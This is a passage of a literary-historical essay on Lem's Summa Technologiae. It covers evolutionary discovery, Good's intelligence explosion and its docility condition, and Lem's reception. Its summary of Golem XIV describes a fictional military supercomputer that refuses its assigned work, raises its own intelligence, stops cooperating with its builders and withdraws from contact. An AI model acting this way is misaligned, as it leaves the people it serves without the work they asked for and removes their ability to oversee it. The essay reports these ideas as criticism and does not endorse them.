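Later generations repeat the procedure at a higher level. The theory of pendulums might compete with theories of springs and vibrating strings until a general theory of oscillation remained. Lem calls this the tree of evolution turned upside down, because evolution began with one kind of cell and branched into millions of species, while the farm begins with many phenomena and moves toward one theory. A theory of everything that exists would be at the top, but he considers it unattainable.

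### Why Lem does not start from noise

Ashby's amplifier also combines variety with selection, but Ashby was willing to start with pure chance. As Lem retells the idea, a butterfly's wings might happen to beat out the binomial theorem in Morse code, and the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell it out several hundred thousand times a second. Lem accepts this but thinks it is useless, because every such message is lost among billions of meaningless ones and a filter would still have to do all the work of finding it.

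Lem wants to start with much less variety, but of an organized kind, like that of a fertilized egg. He thinks mathematics already supplies something similar. Mathematicians produce orderly structures with no particular use in mind, and sometimes a scientist finds that one of them fits the world. Arthur Cayley invented the algebra of matrices decades before Werner Heisenberg needed it for quantum mechanics.

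This is an improvement on noise, but it shifts much of the difficulty to choosing the starting carriers. Three trillion carriers could cover every rule for five yes-or-no variables about 700 times, but only one in six million of the rules for six variables. The starting carriers must therefore already contain a good part of the answer. Lem partly accepts this, since he wants to supply the farm with existing human knowledge, including knowledge of what is worth studying. He says starting from scratch might take as long as biological evolution did. But even with that knowledge, somebody would still have to find molecules that behave roughly like a phenomenon whose law nobody knows yet.

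### Where the farm could fail

Selection can't go faster than the phenomenon being predicted. If each reading distinguishes only two states and eliminates half of the carriers, narrowing three trillion carriers to one takes about 42 readings. A pendulum can supply these in a minute or so, while a yearly harvest would take 42 years. More detailed readings would speed this up, and so could old records, although Lem doesn't suggest using them. But there are no records of events that have never happened, which are often the ones people most want to predict.

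After 42 such readings, about one carrier would be left even if all of them had guessed at random. Lem describes the same problem elsewhere in the book, when he discusses telepathy. Five hundred psychologists run tests, and those with poor results give up, until only five or six are left. These have had positive results several times in a row and can't be persuaded that it was luck. On the farm, ten further readings would easily fix this by reducing the expected number of lucky survivors to less than 0.001.

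Selection has a harder time choosing between carriers that predict equally well. Near the Earth's surface, a pendulum's period in seconds is about twice the square root of its length in metres. A carrier with this constant built in and a carrier that takes the strength of gravity into account will make the same predictions in one laboratory, however often the selection repeats. To separate them, someone has to move the pendulum to a place where gravity is different. The astronomer Jean Richer did so in 1672, when he found that a clock set in Paris lost about two and a half minutes a day in Cayenne, near the equator. Lem's farm has no step for deciding which new experiment to try.

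A carrier could also pass every sieve without predicting anything if it stuck to every kind of speck. Chemists know this problem from a technique they have used since 1990. They take a pool of trillions of random RNA molecules, keep those that bind to a chosen target, copy them and repeat. Molecules that merely stick to the apparatus also survive, so chemists often add rounds to remove them. The technique shows that part of Lem's idea works, but the RNA molecules only fit a fixed target and don't develop alongside a changing one.

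Lem hoped that carriers could model five or six bodies attracting one another, free from the limits of formal mathematics. Computers can already calculate such motions step by step. But the motion is often chaotic, so a tiny initial error grows until the prediction is worthless, and a molecular carrier would start with errors too. Lem would use feedback to keep the carriers matched to the real bodies, but constant correction makes the result less of a prediction.

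Finally, people have to get the theory out of the chemicals. Lem says they can translate it into a language they understand, but he gives no method. In the case of the pendulum, they would need to find the square root in a container of polymer, perhaps by growing carriers for different lengths and timing them, which is much the same experiment as timing the pendulums. Lem might reply that a technologist doesn't need the formula, just as a gardener can pick apples without knowing how the tree made them. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict or build something, but a scientist who wanted an explanation would still have to look for one.

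Lem admits how little of this anyone could build. He compares himself to a man who taught dragon fighting but whose student could never find a dragon. Nobody knew how to build a carrier or where to look for the material.

### Evolving equations and programs

Variation and selection have since produced scientific results, but mostly in the formal languages that Lem wanted to avoid. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University used a computer to evolve equations that matched recordings of moving objects, including a double pendulum. The program altered and recombined equations, kept those that fitted best, and arrived at known laws such as the conservation of energy. A main difficulty was that some equations hold for any data and so give no information about pendulums. Lem knew this problem and gave "all people are mortal" as an example of a theory that is entirely credible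 and almost worthless. Schmidt and Lipson addressed the problem by also requiring an equation to predict how the variables change relative to each other.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, evolves computer programs. People provide a starting program and an automatic test. Language models propose changes to the program, the test scores the results, and the best programs become the material for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs.

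There is no sign that AlphaEvolve's designers had Lem in mind, but it resembles his farm more than Ashby's filter in one respect. Its changes come from models trained on vast amounts of human writing and code, so they are organized variety and not noise. It differs from the farm in most other respects. AlphaEvolve's test is a program, so selection can run as fast as the computer allows, without waiting for a pendulum or a harvest. The result is code, which people can read and check. These advantages come from using a formal language and are available only where someone can write down exactly what counts as success. Lem had in mind living things and societies, for which this is rarely possible.

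### The flood of answers

In a long note, Lem warns that even a farm that worked perfectly could worsen the excess of information it was designed to solve. The farm is "mindless", so it might establish that people can travel between galaxies and also that they could dye Jupiter's clouds golden, without indicating which result is more important or whether people should do either.

Lem imagines a farm that opens in the early Middle Ages and supplies knowledge of atomic technology, cybernetics and radio astronomy. People of the time could absorb hardly any of it, and they would have no sensible way to decide which technologies to develop. He argues that if a farm moved too far ahead of its civilization, nobody would have criteria for discarding irrelevant information, and the "megabyte bomb" of information would become a "gigabyte bomb".

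Lem would therefore give the farm specific tasks and keep its selectors under the influence of intelligent beings. This is sensible, but it means the farm's useful output still depends on how much people can read and judge, which is the limit the farm was supposed to remove.

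## How far Lem anticipated the intelligence explosion, and how he has been read

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published a short argument that researchers still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

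The argument describes a loop in which more intelligence leads to better designs, and better designs to more intelligence. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the improvement could also level off. Suppose the first machine is 100 points better than its designers on some scale, and each later machine gains half as much as the one before. The machines keep improving, but none gets more than 200 points above the designers. For an explosion, the gains can't keep shrinking like this as the machines get better.

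Good's idea often appears beside an older one from the mathematician Stanisław Ulam. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, Ulam recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In that sentence, Ulam describes technology and human life in general and doesn't mention machines that design machines. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) quotes both Ulam and Good. By 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge was predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) opens with this forecast.

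### How close Lem came to Good's loop

Lem expected machines far above the human level, and he expected some of their results to be beyond human understanding. His list of ways past the information barrier includes building "ever greater" intelligence amplifiers that would quickly surpass scientists. He attributes this prospect to "many cyberneticists" rather than presenting it as his own idea.

Lem doesn't say who would build the later amplifiers. In Good's argument, the earlier machines would build them. Lem doesn't make that claim when he explains the amplifier, but he comes close at the end of his discussion of black boxes. There he mentions boxes that would become "creators of Technology", but adds that he has no ambition to fantasize about them.

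His last chapter has a part called "The Autoevolutionary Machine", but the chapter is mainly about redesigning living things, including people. *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018) treats this "autoevolution" of humanity as the central project of Lem's book. Konior quotes a passage in which Lem imagines a plan for the "next model of Homo sapiens", spread over centuries or even millennia. If the new people were better at planning their own successors, this would be a loop like Good's, but a very slow one based on human biology.

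Lem's own feedback loop connects science, technology and the recruitment of scientists. It makes the number of journals double every fifteen years, and the doubling time stays the same. In an intelligence explosion the doubling time would presumably shrink, because better designers would also work faster. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, starting with fifteen years, any number of doublings would fit into thirty years. (Physical limits would stop a real process well before that.)

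Lem uses the word "explosion" for the growth of science, and he thought that growth was about to end. He compares a civilization that uses up its supply of scientists to a star that burns its matter in a single flare. Von Neumann seems to have imagined progress becoming too fast for human affairs to continue as before, while Lem expected the growth of science to level off.

Lem may also have doubted that greater intelligence automatically improves the ability to design. Zylinska's introduction reports the Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski's observation that Lem rejected this assumption. One reason for doubt is that the amplifier is a black box. Neither its builder nor the amplifier itself would know how it works, so a machine with an IQ of 10,000, Lem's figure, would not automatically know how to build one with an IQ of 20,000. Good could reply that the machine would still be better at running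 experiments than its builders, who had no theory either. That reply seems sound, since people can do trial and error well or badly.

The two men also had different timescales in mind. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Lem suggested that cybernetics might need another hundred or even a thousand years to catch up with what evolution had achieved.

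### Would artificial scientists only postpone the crisis?

*Scientists in silico?* also quotes Bertram Bowden's remark that there is no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Lem's information barrier answers this objection, because human reproduction is too slow for a science that needs twice as many people every ten years. But Lem thought that even large numbers of artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number could not grow forever either.

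That argument is about the number of researchers, while Good's is about their ability. Owczarek (2019), in *Rozum wyzwolony*, explains a similar distinction made by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI. A collective superintelligence gets its power from many systems working together, while a qualitative one is much more intelligent than a human mind and at least as fast. Lem's artificial scientists belong to the first kind and his amplifier to the second. Lem counted the amplifier as a possible way to win the game with Nature, so his pessimism about artificial scientists does not extend to machines that keep getting better.

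Part of Good's loop already exists. AI systems help people build better AI systems, although nobody fully understands how the systems work. This counts against the idea that a black box cannot help improve black boxes.

The loop may not lead to an explosion. If AI doubled the pace of research only once, growth would be faster but still exponential, with a shorter, constant doubling time. Under Lem's cube-root rule, twice as many discoveries require eight times as many researchers. If the discoveries are about how to build artificial researchers, the loop keeps its pace only if each doubling of discoveries makes the machine workforce eight times as productive, through better machines or more of them. Progress slows if the gain is smaller and speeds up if it is larger. The cube root may be a poor guide to AI research, but with any other exponent we would still have to ask whether each doubling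 of discoveries raises productivity by more than the next doubling requires.

Even a loop that kept its pace might not solve the crisis Lem was worried about, which concerned all of science, including choosing what to study and absorbing what others have found. Faster research could make that crisis worse if it produces results more quickly than people or machines can sort them.

### Who was first?

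Lem's book appeared a year before Good's paper, but the two men were working at about the same time. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good traces the paper to talks in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished the first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. On Lem.pl, Lem gives 1963 as the year he wrote the *Summa*. Good can therefore hardly have taken his argument from Lem's book, which was not yet out.

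It is also uncertain how much of the English text dates from 1964. The first edition of Lem's book had 470 pages, and the "expanded" second edition of 1967 had 579, even though Majewski notes that Lem had by then removed the original first chapter, on art and technology. The black boxes go back to the first edition, since the philosopher Wacław Mejbaum attacked them in a discussion in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne* that Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, dates to 1965. Lem's chapter also calls the thalidomide affair, which broke in 1961, "recent". Neither detail shows when he wrote the sentence about ever greater amplifiers. The date matters little for priority, because even the later text of that sentence lacks Good's loop.

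Lem was sensitive about who had such ideas first. He called George Dyson's late-1990s book *Darwin Among the Machines* decent work but complained that it had come out thirty years after his own. Leś replies that Dyson was developing an 1863 essay by the English writer Samuel Butler, and that Butler therefore preceded Lem by a hundred years.

The later debate seems to have developed without Lem. Owczarek notes that Vinge built on Good. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) traces the idea through von Neumann, Turing, Good and Vinge. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced on Bookmate, Bostrom writes that Good might have been the first to state its essentials. Language was probably one reason for Lem's absence. Lem Wiki lists two Russian editions of *Summa Technologiae* from 1968, but the English translation did not appear until 2013.

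### A machine that improves itself: Golem XIV

Lem came closer to Good's loop in his fiction. *Golem XIV* consists mostly of lectures by a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with a foreword by an invented editor. Lem published the first part in 1973 and the complete text in 1981. An English translation appeared in 1985 in the collection *Imaginary Magnitude*.

In the story, the American military builds a series of ever more powerful computers to get the ultimate strategist. Golem XIV refuses the job, and the editor comments that the highest reason cannot be the lowest slave. The machine has become conscious and begun to raise its own intelligence, but pauses for a while so that it can still talk to people. It has no emotions or desire for power, only curiosity, and it puts on a personality when it speaks to humans. Eventually it falls silent, and nobody knows why.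 Another machine, Honest Annie, had already cut itself off from the outside world.

Golem does not meet Good's condition that the machine be docile, though it neither fights its makers nor hurts anyone. It loses interest in what they want, and then apparently in them.

Golem's rise is less smooth than an intelligence explosion. Owczarek describes a hierarchy of minds with barriers between the levels, which a mind can cross only upward. People are at the bottom, Golem is above them and Honest Annie is higher still. Golem depends on an outside supply of energy for most of the story, while Annie can release energy just by thinking. Golem also has a low opinion of biological evolution because, it says, whatever evolution builds is less perfect than its builder. It considers complicated animals a step down from the microorganisms that came before them, which are nearly immortal and can live on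 sunlight. In Good's intelligence explosion, by contrast, machines design machines better than themselves.

Owczarek reads Golem as an example of the technological singularity and considers the intelligence explosion the version of that idea closest to Lem. This seems fair for *Golem XIV*. But the book's first part came out eight years after Good's paper, and a story can portray a machine that improves itself without showing that anyone could build one.

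### Kołakowski, Jarzębski and Lem's own verdict

The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski wrote the best-known early review, in the November 1964 issue of the literary monthly *Twórczość*. He admired the book's intelligence and admitted he could not judge it properly. He complained that Lem mixed information with fantasy until the fantasies looked as realistic as plans for a new bridge over the Vistula. In Poland, he added, people were still dreaming of razor blades that shaved and of a telephone line from Warsaw to the suburb of Pruszków that did not cut out. He called Lem a "brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy", meaning someone who believes that every real human problem has a technological solution.

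Lem never forgot being called an ideologist of technology. In his reply to the discussion in *Studia Filozoficzne*, he said he was one only in the sense that someone in a dinghy in the middle of the sea believes in oars and a sail. Leś thinks Kołakowski was short-sighted on this point. Lem's case against letting machines govern a society supports Leś, since a technocrat would be unlikely to make it.

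The quarrel resumed in 1991, when Lem published an article arguing that virtual reality had fulfilled one of the predictions Kołakowski had dismissed. Kołakowski replied in the same magazine that Lem was upset because humankind did not admire him enough, and said he remembered his own review as mostly praise. Majewski thinks the conflict rested on a misunderstanding, since the review had not condemned the book outright. Lem later admitted to some triumphalism, but he still compared his own version of virtual reality to a new Mercedes and the existing one to a steam-powered three-wheeler of 1769. In Majewski's account, the two men argued about philosophy, technology and simulated worlds, but not about self-improving machines.

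Jarzębski's criticism bears more directly on the intelligence explosion. According to Zylinska, he sees a logical weakness in Lem's belief that reason can develop without limit, overtake human intelligence and move in unknown and possibly dangerous directions, perhaps toward a cosmic death. The objection would also apply to Good, because neither he nor Lem shows that intelligence can keep increasing. It is stronger against Lem, because he recognizes in his discussion of the information barrier that exponential growth usually ends, but gives no comparable account of what might limit a machine's intelligence.

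Lem was proud of the book as a whole. In *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*, Prisco quotes him from 1992 calling it "remarkably successful" because so much of it had come true. But on Lem.pl, Lem writes that he was wrong to assume that people would soon create artificial intelligence. Majewski similarly judges that the chapter on intellectronics has held up worst, because computers developed in a different direction. Lem died in 2006, and Majewski's book first came out in Polish in 2007, long before AI systems could find new proofs in mathematics. Lem's admission is still correct about the timing, but Majewski's judgment is now less convincing, at least about black boxes.

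### Readers since the translation

The claim that Lem foresaw a singularity comes mostly from reviewers of the 2013 translation. Simon Ings, in a *New Scientist* review quoted in Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, includes "technological singularity" in a list of things Lem got right or even predicted. Prisco credits Lem with his own "grim, sober" version and compares it to Vinge's, citing Lem's remark that thinking machines may bring surprises and dangers nobody can yet imagine. The remark resembles Vinge's idea of a point beyond which people cannot foresee events, but Lem doesn't explain there what would cause an explosion. Prisco also warns that Lem was not a singularity enthusiast, since he suspected that future generations might lose interest in such powers, as people lost interest in making gold.

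An essay in Nautilus compares Lem with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around the middle of this century and hopes to live to see it. The essay draws from Lem the bleaker idea that a technological civilization can avoid decay only if humans become obsolete in one form or another. This reading fits the *Summa* reasonably well, because all of Lem's ways past the information barrier take the work of discovery away from human scientists.

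Konior is more interested in what happens to human understanding. She argues that gnostic machines may already exist in the form of deep learning systems whose workings nobody can interpret. One of her examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold is only a partial match, because it produces shapes, which biologists can understand and check, while Lem's gnostic machine was supposed to produce theories. Still, her reading doesn't depend on a runaway growth of intelligence, and it stays closer to Lem's text than the comparison with Vinge does.

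Other readers have looked for something besides successful predictions. Hayles, in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae*, values the book mainly for ideas that nobody has yet taken up seriously and for how it helps explain Lem's fiction. Leś finds that its popularity among English-language readers has a nostalgic quality, because they came to the forecasts after many had already come true.
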